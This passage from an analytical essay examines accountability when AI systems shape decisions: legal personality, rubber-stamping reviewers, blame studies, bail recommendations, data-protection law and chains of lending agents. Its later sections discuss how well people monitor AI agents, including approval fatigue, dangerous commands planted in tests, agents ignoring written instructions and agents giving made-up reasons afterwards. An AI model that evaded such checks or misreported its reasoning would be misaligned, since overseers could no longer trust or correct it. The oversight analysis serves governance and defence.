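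The main objection is that people could use an electronic person to avoid liability, as Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). Suppose the software firm gives its scoring system legal personality and a fund of €1 million, and the system then causes losses of €5 million. If the firm's own liability ends with the fund, the victims bear the other €4 million. The firm also has less reason to prevent large losses, because it will never pay for more than the first million.

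Companies raise the same problem, since their shareholders normally lose only what they invested. But a company has directors with legal duties, and a court can question and sometimes punish them. An electronic person would have nobody in that position unless the law required someone to fill it, and then it would be simpler to make that person or their employer directly liable.

It is also unclear whether a machine can be accountable in any useful sense. Lechterman reports an argument by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that AI systems cannot be responsible for wrongdoing, because they lack the relevant mental states, but can be accountable, because people can modify or delete them. Deleting a dangerous system protects people, but it is closer to scrapping a car with faulty brakes than to holding someone to account. The lender would bear the cost of replacing the system,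 and no one would have received an explanation from the model.

The Commission never proposed the new status. More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against it in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself called for the law to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

The debate has also continued outside the EU institutions. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech to AI scientists on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) objected that legal personality for AI could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity". He asked instead for independent supervision and clear responsibility, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for any harm.

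The objection also applies to large banks, which can seem faceless too. But an applicant refused a loan can write to the bank's head of credit, complain to an ombudsman or take the bank to court, and somebody there has the power to change the decision. If she claimed against the scoring system instead, she might get money from its fund, but the system could not give her the loan.

Legal personality would make most sense for an AI system that nobody owns or operates, such as one that keeps running after its developer goes bankrupt. Even then, a compensation fund financed by a levy on developers could pay victims without creating a new kind of legal person. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution listed such a fund as another option.

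## When the person who answers for a decision does not control it

A refused applicant who complains will eventually reach someone at the lender with the right to reverse the refusal, but it is less certain that anyone there made the decision. Although an officer's name is on the refusal, the applicant's chances depend on the AI system if the officer confirms almost everything it recommends.

### Formal and real authority

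Organisations had this problem long before AI. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose a project, and each can spend effort finding out what the projects are worth. The boss can always overrule the subordinate. Her expected gain is

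*q* × *B* + (1 − *q*) × *s* × *α* × *B* − *c*,

where *q* is the chance that she finds out, *s* is the chance that the subordinate does, *B* is what her favourite project is worth to her, *α* is the share of *B* that she gets on average from the subordinate's favourite, and *c* is the cost of her effort. If she finds out, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a project chosen blindly could be much worse. Rubber-stamping is therefore a sensible choice for a boss who knows too little to do better. Overload and urgency both give the subordinate more real authority, since they leave the boss less time to learn.

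In this model, the credit officer is the boss and the system is her subordinate. Suppose that spending 2.4 minutes on each application lets her form her own view of one in ten. She and her colleagues then have real authority over 100 of the day's 1,000 decisions, and the system has real authority over the other 900, although the officers have formal authority over all of them.

A boss who loses control to a human subordinate gets something in return, because the subordinate works harder to find good projects if he expects the boss to accept them. The officers' trust has no such effect on a scoring model, so the lender loses control without this benefit.

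The lender may not control the system either. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the same distinction to language models that companies buy for advice on management decisions. The vendor has already trained the model to favour certain values, and the customer can change the prompts but not that training. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after such training, using 20 scenarios with two options each. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances justified a change. Some of this rigidity is deliberate, because it stops customers from prompting a model to give dangerous advice. But a manager who approves such recommendations answers for priorities that the vendor chose.

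### Less effort with a better machine

The officer's knowledge also depends on how hard she tries, and a good system gives her less reason to try. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to show this. In the model, an organisation gives the final decision either to a person or to an AI. The AI finds out what the options are worth with probability *A*, without extra effort. The person has to work to find out, and does so for the chance of getting the option she prefers.

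If the AI decides, her work matters only when the AI has found nothing. Under a simple formula for how much she dislikes effort, she works hard enough to find the answer with probability 1 − *A*, where *A* is the probability that the AI finds it. If she decides, her probability is 1 − *A* × *β*, where *β* is the share of the benefit from her own preferred choice that she would get from the AI's choice. With an AI that finds the answer 80% of the time and a *β* of one half, she finds it 60% of the time if she decides and 20% if the AI does. If the AI improves to 90%, these figures fall to 55% and 10%. Athey and colleagues call this loss of effort "falling asleep at the wheel".

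A mediocre AI can even leave the organisation worse off. Suppose the best option is worth 100 to the organisation and the person's favourite is worth 80. Without an AI, she always does the work in this version of the model, and the organisation gets 80. With an AI that finds the answer 40% of the time, she puts in less effort and the organisation gets 72, although she still has the final say. The AI has to find the answer at least 80% of the time before the organisation gets 80 again, and at that success rate the organisation would do better to let the AI decide.

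One odd conclusion is that an organisation might want an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or one that picks options its staff dislike, so that the staff keep putting in effort. It would be disgraceful for a lender to refuse good applicants to keep its officers attentive. Planted errors that never reach an applicant might also keep them attentive.

The model leaves out the fear of blame. An officer who may have to justify a bad decision has another reason to read the file, but she also has a reason to agree with the system whatever the file shows.

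### Who takes the blame

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that human operators often protect the technology in a similar way, by absorbing the blame when it fails, so that the system and the company behind it still appear sound.

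One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly ever practised. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift and the plane fell.

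The pilots did make a fatal mistake, which Elish doesn't deny, but the automation had taken over the flying that would have kept them in practice, then returned control when the plane was hardest to fly. The stall warning also stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings, and restarted when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Investigators criticised the training and the warnings too, so the pilots did not absorb all the blame. A credit officer blamed for a wrongly refused loan is less likely to get such an investigation.

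Experiments suggest that people judge a supervisor partly by whether she agreed with the machine. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the radiologist had worked without AI, about 56% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, about 73% did. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, which was not significantly different from 56%.

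Agreeing with a machine that was wrong gave the radiologist little protection, since half the jurors still held the doctor liable. Disagreeing with a machine that was right was much riskier, and 73% held the doctor liable. If these percentages measured the risk of an officer who wanted only to avoid blame, she would need to be about 59% sure that the system was wrong before overriding it, because 0.41 × 73 is about equal to 0.59 × 50, so she would let through a recommendation that she thought 55% likely to be wrong.

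Accepting an AI's advice may protect a physician from liability to a degree that depends on how ordinary the advice is. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI advised either standard or unusual treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Physicians who accepted advice to give standard treatment faced less liability than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual treatment brought no similar benefit.

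People may also be lenient toward the machine. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in cars where a human and a computer shared control. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the computer less than they otherwise would. This is close to what Elish describes. But all three studies asked people to react to short written stories, while a jury hears witnesses and lawyers for days.

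### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

If supervisors fear blame, a recommendation could change what they decide without giving them any new information. In 2011, Kentucky unintentionally created a test of this, which Albright (2025) describes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Kentucky judges usually set bail over the phone within 24 hours of an arrest. A court officer described the case and could mention whether a simple points system rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to release the defendant without requiring money.

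On 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for every defendant rated low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those rated high risk. The points system stayed the same. Judges could still demand money bail if they gave a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that rate rose by 15 percentage points, or about 50%, relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, which hardly changed.

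Part of that rise may have occurred because the law also required the officer to tell the judge the risk rating. This had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing ratings for the first time. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just on either side of the cut-offs, who posed nearly the same risk. On a scale from 0 to 24, a defendant with 13 points had a moderate rating and got a recommendation for release, while one with 14 had a high rating and got none.

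The two groups still differed in other ways. The judge heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and people with 14 points were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Those differences also existed before the law, so Albright measured the gap in release rates at the cut-off before and after June 2011 and subtracted one from the other. As a check, Albright repeated the calculation at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides.

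| Cut-off | Gap in release without money bail before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk (recommendation on one side only) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate risk (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The gap between low and moderate risk was already 80% of its later size before the law. If judges who were new to the ratings reacted to them as the others did, judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points near the upper cut-off. This is an increase of 30% to 40%, because only 16% of defendants with 14 points got such a release.

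The 50% figure also appears as the effect near the cut-off in the March 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* and in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. The lower range in the 2025 version is the better estimate because it removes the effect of newly heard ratings. Even that range means that judges changed a great many decisions when the only new information was a suggestion about what to do.

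The legislature's choice of cut-off gave it a lot of power over those decisions. About 90% of cases scored below the cut-off of 14, whereas judges had been granting release without money bail in 32% of cases. A cut-off of about 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. Either cut-off could be used with the same risk predictions. Similarly, a risk committee that lowers the lender's limit from 20% to 15% will change what the officers decide without changing any risk scores, and no officer's file will mention the committee.

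### Did shared blame change the judges' minds?

Albright's explanation is that people can see when a release goes wrong but not when a detention was unnecessary. A recommendation to release partly protects the judge from criticism because, as Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 15% chance that a defendant will offend or miss court if she releases him, and a 50% chance that demanding money would keep him in jail. She rates how bad each outcome would be for her, giving 10 to the blame for a bad release and 2 to jailing him. Release then has an expected score of 1.5 (15% of 10) and money bail a score of 1 (half of 2), so she demands money. If the recommendation takes away 40% of the blame, the score for release falls to 0.9 and she releases him, even though her opinion of him hasn't changed.

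The main rival explanation is that the recommendation gave judges new information about risk. Albright tested this with people arrested for minor offences who had no risk points. Any judge could tell that they were low risk. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%, an increase that new information can hardly explain.

Other parts of the law, which ran to about 150 pages, could also have had an effect. For example, it told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed who came before the judges. Albright excluded those offences. Any remaining cause would have had to affect people with 13 points but not people with 14, which is possible but unlikely. The data include less than three months from before the law, so the earlier gaps are less certain than the later ones.

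Plain obedience is harder to rule out. The recommendation came from the state legislature, whose laws judges apply. Some judges may have released more people because they thought the state now wanted them to, without considering who would be blamed. Convenience may also have mattered. Giving a reason for disagreeing took only a few words, but on a call lasting a few minutes, even that may have made agreement more attractive. Albright's model compares only information with blame, and the court records don't show what judges were worried about.

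Evidence from elsewhere is consistent with the blame explanation but does not prove it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. But a judge who fears headlines would detain more people with or without an algorithm. A better test would be whether judges also follow more recommendations to release defendants just before an election.

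Tennis offers a cleaner case because umpires gain nothing from either player's success. David Almog and colleagues (2024) compared calls at top tournaments before and after players could ask a camera system to review them. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall once the system could overrule them in public. They also called more balls in, which shifted their errors from wrongly calling balls out to wrongly calling them in. Almog and colleagues concluded that umpires wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a wrong "out" call. People seem to change which mistakes they make when some become more embarrassing than others.

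Kentucky's reform may have helped defendants less than it appears from these numbers. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) found that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright measured the first bail decision, not time in jail, and some people whom judges spared money bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway.

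The study shows that a recommendation can change decisions by itself. Shared blame is a good explanation, though obedience to the legislature might explain much of the effect. The difference matters to the lender because its officers owe no obedience to a software firm. If they want to avoid blame, they will follow a "refuse" on the screen because it protects them. A vendor's recommendation might have less effect if the Kentucky judges were acting out of respect for the law.

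Following a recommendation for a poor reason can still produce a better decision. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so a judge who follows it to protect herself may benefit defendants. But when the system is wrong, the same motive will keep her from correcting it.

### Matching accountability to control

One remedy is to make people answer only for what they control. *Taming artificial intelligence* (Grote, Parker and Crowston, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of "control–accountability alignment". In this theory, people have control when they understand what is happening, can predict what comes next and can influence it. Accountability gives them a reason to use that control to prevent harm.

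Accountability and control can fall to different parties. An officer may be accountable for a score that she can't influence, and a software firm may control the score without answering for it. Grote and colleagues point out that these problems can reinforce each other when whoever has control passes accountability to someone who has no control. An organisation that shifts accountability in this way creates a moral crumple zone.

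The theory moves accountability around according to how far the system adapts by itself:

- With a simple system that users can understand and correct, users answer for the results, and developers answer for giving them the means of control.
- If users can no longer understand the system, developers answer for the results too. They might freeze the model once it is accurate enough, so that it stops changing in use.
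- If developers can't fully predict the system either, they should limit where it works, for example by letting a face recognition system judge only well-lit photographs.
- If executives insist on pushing the technology beyond what their own developers can control, the executives should answer for it.

Most lenders' systems probably fall under the second heading. The software firm would then answer for the score, and the officer would answer for whether she opened the file and acted on what she could see. This seems right, and it is fairer than holding someone responsible because their name is on the refusal.

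The evidence for the theory is weaker than the argument for it. Grote and colleagues cite research in which accountability was less stressful for people with more autonomy at work, and research in which it reduced biased judgements only if people understood the bias. These findings suggest that accountability without control or knowledge does little good, but they do not show that AI systems cause less harm where companies follow the theory. The theory is also hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of control and a firm could describe almost any arrangement as aligned.

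The theory's account of how to reach alignment is more doubtful. Under the theory, developers, users and their managers negotiate over control and accountability throughout the life of the system, looking for terms that benefit them all. A developer might accept that a more transparent model leads to fewer errors and so fewer claims. But a large AI company can often get the same protection more cheaply by shifting the risk to its customers. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm.

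Applicants take no part in these negotiations. Grote and colleagues consider their interests only indirectly, assuming that applicants benefit when everyone else's control and accountability match. But the lender and the software firm could agree on an arrangement that suits them both and leaves a refused applicant with nobody who will review her case. Much then depends, for her, on what the law requires of the person who signs.

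### Real involvement or a signature

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

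The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies an incentive to add a human who confirms every decision. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines finalized in 2018, under which a company can't escape the article by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement.

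In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to explain her score. SCHUFA refused to give details and said that it only supplied information, while its customers made the decisions. But the German court handling the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. In its judgment of December 2023, the CJEU therefore treated the score itself as the automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

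The Court looked for real authority, although it did not use the term. The bank had the right to decide, but SCHUFA's score determined the outcome. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

The judgment sets no threshold for how often a bank must follow a score before it is drawing strongly on it. The share of recommendations that officers change can be a misleading measure. Officers who change three in a thousand may be rubber-stamping, or they may be working carefully with an excellent system. Officers who change 105 in a thousand are clearly intervening, but the earlier calculations suggest that 45 of those changes could be mistakes. A court would learn more from how long each file was open, what the officer looked at, and whether she caught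 errors that the lender had planted as a test.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 in a case about Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software detected possible fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge those staff had, and that nobody had spoken to the drivers first. It concluded that the human intervention was not much more than symbolic.

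#### The United Kingdom

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act makes the question of rubber-stamping explicit, but it sets no minimum for how long a reviewer must spend on a decision or how much they must know.

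Since 5 February 2026, people subject to significant automated decisions have had the right to receive information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq (2026) notes in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. Huq turns to the Tameside duty, an older public law rule that officials must take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision. The duty could help someone if a council refuses them housing after an AI recommendation, but it does not bind private lenders.

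*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the September report of the Joint Committee on Human Rights as saying that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act in the time available.

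Independence is a demanding test, because to meet it a lender would probably need its officers to judge at least some applications before they saw the recommendation. The law doesn't require this, and so far the committee has only made recommendations to the government.

#### California

California's privacy regulator included a more detailed test in its rules on automated decision-making technology, completed in 2025. The rules apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making on matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Among other things, they must tell people about the technology, give them access to information and often let them opt out.

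A business is exempt from these duties if a human who meets three conditions is involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The lender's officers could meet the first and third conditions after a day's training and a memo from the head of credit. The second is harder, because an officer who looks only at the recommendation doesn't meet it. This condition makes the California test better than asking only whether a person approved the result. But the test doesn't mention time, so an officer could open every document for a few seconds and claim to have reviewed it. California's privacy statute also exempts personal information covered by a federal financial privacy law, so many loan applicants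 will get little from the rules even though the rules list lending.

#### The AI Act

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would keep a system in the EU AI Act's high-risk category even with a human involved, which removes much of the incentive to appoint a reviewer in name only. The guidelines classify systems by their intended purpose, and the Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes software that produces recommendations. A credit-scoring system is therefore high-risk whether it refuses applicants itself or advises an officer to refuse them.

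The Act exempts systems on its high-risk list that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A program that only sorts applications by date might qualify. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, as credit scoring does. The guidelines are only a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because the CJEU has final authority to interpret the Act.

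The AI Act's approach seems better than removing the safeguards when a person is involved. Under Article 22, the UK's act and California's rules, a lender can avoid the safeguards by persuading a regulator that its officers really decide, and the regulator has to find out whether they do. Under the AI Act, the lender has the same system-level duties either way, so it gains nothing by pretending. It must still appoint competent supervisors, but it could appoint people who do little more than sign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises, and the legal scholar Ben Green would require public bodies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

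## When decisions are spread over many people and AI agents

Asking whether an officer really decides makes sense only if there is one decision for her to make. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a network of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through several steps and act through software tools instead of only giving advice. It buys a document agent, an income agent, a fraud agent and a letter agent from four suppliers. It builds a pricing agent itself, along with a coordinating agent that shares out the work. Each application involves eight actions:

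1. The coordinating agent opens the application and assigns the tasks.
2. The document agent reads the payslips.
3. The document agent checks the identity papers.
4. The income agent estimates the applicant's monthly income.
5. The fraud agent scores the risk of fraud.
6. The pricing agent looks for an interest rate that covers the risk.
7. The coordinating agent turns the result into a grant or a refusal.
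8. The letter agent writes to the applicant.

The agents take 8,000 actions a day to process 1,000 applications, or eight for each application. Suppose the network gets 10% of applications wrong, as the old model did. If any wrong action spoils an application and errors are independent, only about 1.3% of actions are wrong (0.987⁸ ≈ 0.90). Anyone who inspects the network one action at a time will therefore think it works very well.

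### One refusal, step by step

A hospital porter applies for a loan. His payslip shows €600 a week, or €2,600 a month, but the document agent records the €600 as monthly pay. The income agent accepts the figure. The fraud agent finds that his rent, €850 a month, is more than his recorded pay, treats this as a sign of hidden income, and raises his fraud score. The pricing agent calculates that a rate high enough to cover the risk would exceed the lender's maximum, so it returns "no offer". The coordinating agent converts that into a refusal, and the letter agent tells the porter that the lender cannot offer him a loan based on the information he provided.

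Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that one agent's mistake can spread to others. In its example, an agent invents an inventory figure, and other agents, though they handle that input correctly, order far too much or too little.

None of the lender's agents was assigned to check whether a porter could live on €600 a month. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), describes this weakness using the "zone of indifference", a term from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If every agent has a wide zone, mistakes pass quickly down a long chain. The paper proposes that agents question a request that breaks no rule but looks odd in context.

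It is also hard to say which agent refused the porter. The pricing agent never received his payslip, and the coordinating agent only converted "no offer" into a refusal. The independent researcher Solozobov (2026) calls this "decision diffusion" in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*.

### Override when nobody can check every step

The lender now has ten officers, who each spend seven hours a day checking agents' actions at two minutes a check. Together they can check 2,100 of the 8,000 actions, or about 26%. Checking everything would take 39 officers. In management, "span of control" means the number of people one manager can supervise well. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to establish the equivalent number for agents.

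Evidence from programming suggests that people are bad at checking long series of small actions. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Users seem to read the plans but approve individual commands with little attention, though some may reject a plan because they want something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such approvals to "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

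Anthropic also published a test with 1,053 paid testers. According to the software developer Simon Willison, one permission request partway through each session was for a clearly dangerous command, planted without the tester's knowledge. The software site Hyrax reports that the testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

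An officer who makes a check every two minutes reaches her fiftieth after an hour and 40 minutes. If the officers choose actions at random, their 2,100 checks will include about 28 errors, and at a catch rate of 5% they would find one or two of them. Credit officers may well do better than paid testers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making the classifier the default. But Bainbridge's account of monitoring would predict the decline during a session.

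Experienced users seem to supervise AI agents differently from new ones. According to a summary on the online wiki jc-aiwiki of Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Code use, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. They may have been moving from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from the report, notes that manual approval was the default setting, so some of the change may reflect users adjusting the product to their preferences.

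#### Choosing what to check

The lender can set limits in advance, which work even when no officer is watching but catch only the mistakes that somebody thought of. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential stating which records the agent may use and the most it may pay out, and the hardware blocks anything else. IMDA prefers such built-in limits to written instructions, which an agent may ignore. A rule that blocked any full-time income below the minimum wage would have stopped the porter's application at the fourth step.

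The lender could also require a person's approval only before acts that are hard to undo, such as paying out a loan or sending a refusal. With one check per application, the ten officers would have 4.2 minutes for each. They would again be approving a single recommendation, but it would depend on seven earlier steps. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests into three groups, based on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It proposes fixes for another 30%, which an engineer must approve, and does not touch the remaining 10%.

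The lender can measure how well the agents are doing by checking a sample of their actions. If officers examined 400 random actions a day, they would find about five errors, and after a month the lender would have a fair idea of which agent caused most of them. But the sample would leave out nearly all the applicants who were wrongly refused.

Escalation means that agents call for help. In Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, the system can give the task to another agent after a failure that is easy to reverse, but it must stop the work or bring in a person after a serious, irreversible one. Escalation would not have helped the porter, because no agent detected a failure. Whichever mixture the lender chooses, it should write it down before building the network. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) criticize developers for burying such choices in prompts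 and software settings. They propose a policy document that states what an agent may do, at which level of authority, and how control returns to people.

#### Stopping one agent

Suppose an officer discovers the confusion between weekly and monthly pay at 11 o'clock and switches off the document agent. The income agent still has the morning's figures in its queue, the fraud agent has stored the high scores, and the letter agent keeps sending refusals. To stop the harm, the lender must know which agents received the wrong figures, hold their work, and rerun the affected applications.

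Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that cancel permissions along the whole chain when one agent behaves suspiciously. This prevents further actions but does not correct the fraud scores. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD limits the spread beforehand by confining each agent built into a supplier's software to that supplier's system by default, so it cannot act freely across the company.

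### Piecing the decision together afterwards

When the porter complains, the lender has to find out why he was refused. Each agent can give a true reason. The fraud agent can report that his rent exceeds his income, and the pricing agent that no permitted rate would cover the risk. Neither reason would help him much, but "we recorded your income as €600 a month" would let him spot the mistake at once. To tell him that, the lender has to trace the refusal back through the handovers.

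Every action ends in a handover, either to the next agent or to the applicant. If the lender fully records each of a decision's eight handovers 95% of the time, independently of the others, it can fully reconstruct only about 66% of decisions (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). On an ordinary day, about 337 applications would have at least one gap. To reconstruct 95% of decisions, the lender would need to record each handover about 99.4% of the time. Some gaps do no harm, but in the porter's case the whole explanation depends on what the document agent passed to the income agent.

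Even a complete software log of the ordinary kind may not be enough because, as Solozobov points out, it records what an agent did but not why the agent was allowed to do it. The instructions and reasoning behind an action often disappear when the agent finishes its task. He compared four kinds of decision system on six types of evidence an investigator would need. Systems of fixed rules produce five of the six without extra recording equipment, and networks of agents produce none. These are his own judgements about system designs, so they do not show how often real investigations fail.

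For each step, he would record the task the agent received, the rules and limits it checked, any work it passed on and why, and the result. He does not ask for a transcript of the model's reasoning. Since a model can generate a made-up reason afterwards, he wants independent evidence for the recorded reason, such as an automatic check showing that the agent consulted the limit. Even a perfect record would contain only what the agents received. It would show an income of €600 at every step, and an investigator would still need the payslip to check that figure.

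#### Identities, signatures and a common number

To record who did what, the lender must be able to tell its agents apart. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity, linking it to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and keeping all identities in a central register. The record should also show whether an agent acted on its own or on behalf of a particular person. This is difficult with today's identity systems, which are usually designed for one user with fixed permissions. An agent may work for several people with different permissions, or create other agents to do part of a job.

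An agent creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signed message came from that agent and that nobody has altered it. The document agent might sign a statement that it read €600 as monthly pay on the second page of an application. If every agent also attaches the same application number to its records, the lender can collect them in one log and put them in order. The signature proves that the €600 figure came from the document agent, even though it was the wrong amount for a month.

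The chain may extend beyond the companies the lender knows. Suppose the document supplier sends handwritten payslips to another firm's agent. The lender has no contract with that firm and may not be able to inspect its work. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, the document agent would check the other agent's work, sign a report on it and pass it up the chain. The lender would then monitor how well its supplier monitors others.

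This is sensible, but a supplier can sign a report it prepared carelessly. A large AI company may also refuse to provide the records, and Solozobov accepts that his scheme fails in that case. The lender's best chance to get the records is before it signs the contract. If a supplier refuses, IMDA suggests using another one, building the agent in-house, or giving it less to do.

### Many hands and one name

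The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, when he wrote about government officials. He wanted to judge individuals by what they had done and known. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top ignores people lower down who knew better, and that blaming everyone collectively hides the differences between them.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all played some part, but an investigator could at least question each of them. At the lender, several of the participants are software agents, so Thompson's approach leads to the people who chose, built and connected those agents, most of whom never heard of the porter.

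A chain of delegation is meant to connect every action to a named person. Suppose the head of credit authorises the coordinating agent to refuse applications and grant loans of up to €20,000. The coordinating agent can pass on only part of that authority. The document agent may read the porter's papers but not write to him, and the letter agent may write to him but not change his rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets the general rule that an agent can have no more authority than whoever delegated to it, and that every handover must leave a record. An investigator can then trace the refusal to the head of credit.

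It would be unfair to blame her for every misread payslip. But she can answer for the authority she gave, including whether the network should have been able to refuse people whose income had not been checked, and for what she did when the samples showed errors. Without that distinction, the chain would easily create moral crumple zones, in which people are blamed for failures they had little control over.

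#### Three proposals compared

Tomašev and colleagues rely mainly on contracts. Each party answers to whoever hired it for its whole task, including any part it subcontracts. The lender would claim against the document supplier, which would claim against the firm that read the handwriting. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

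An agent has no money of its own, so in practice the supplier that owns it would have to accept the liability, and many suppliers will refuse or charge a lot for it. The alternative is to ask the person again, which works well if it happens rarely. If every application triggers a request, the officers will go back to just clicking "approve". The paper also describes hypothetical markets in which agents bid for tasks and put down deposits that they lose if the work fails. A lender with four suppliers can probably get most of the benefit from ordinary contracts.

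Solozobov leaves the question of who should be accountable to law and ethics, and specifies the evidence needed to settle it: what each agent was authorised to do, within what limits, and which part of the result it produced. He expects that nobody could attribute responsibility without such records, and that doing so would still become harder with them as chains grow longer and branch.

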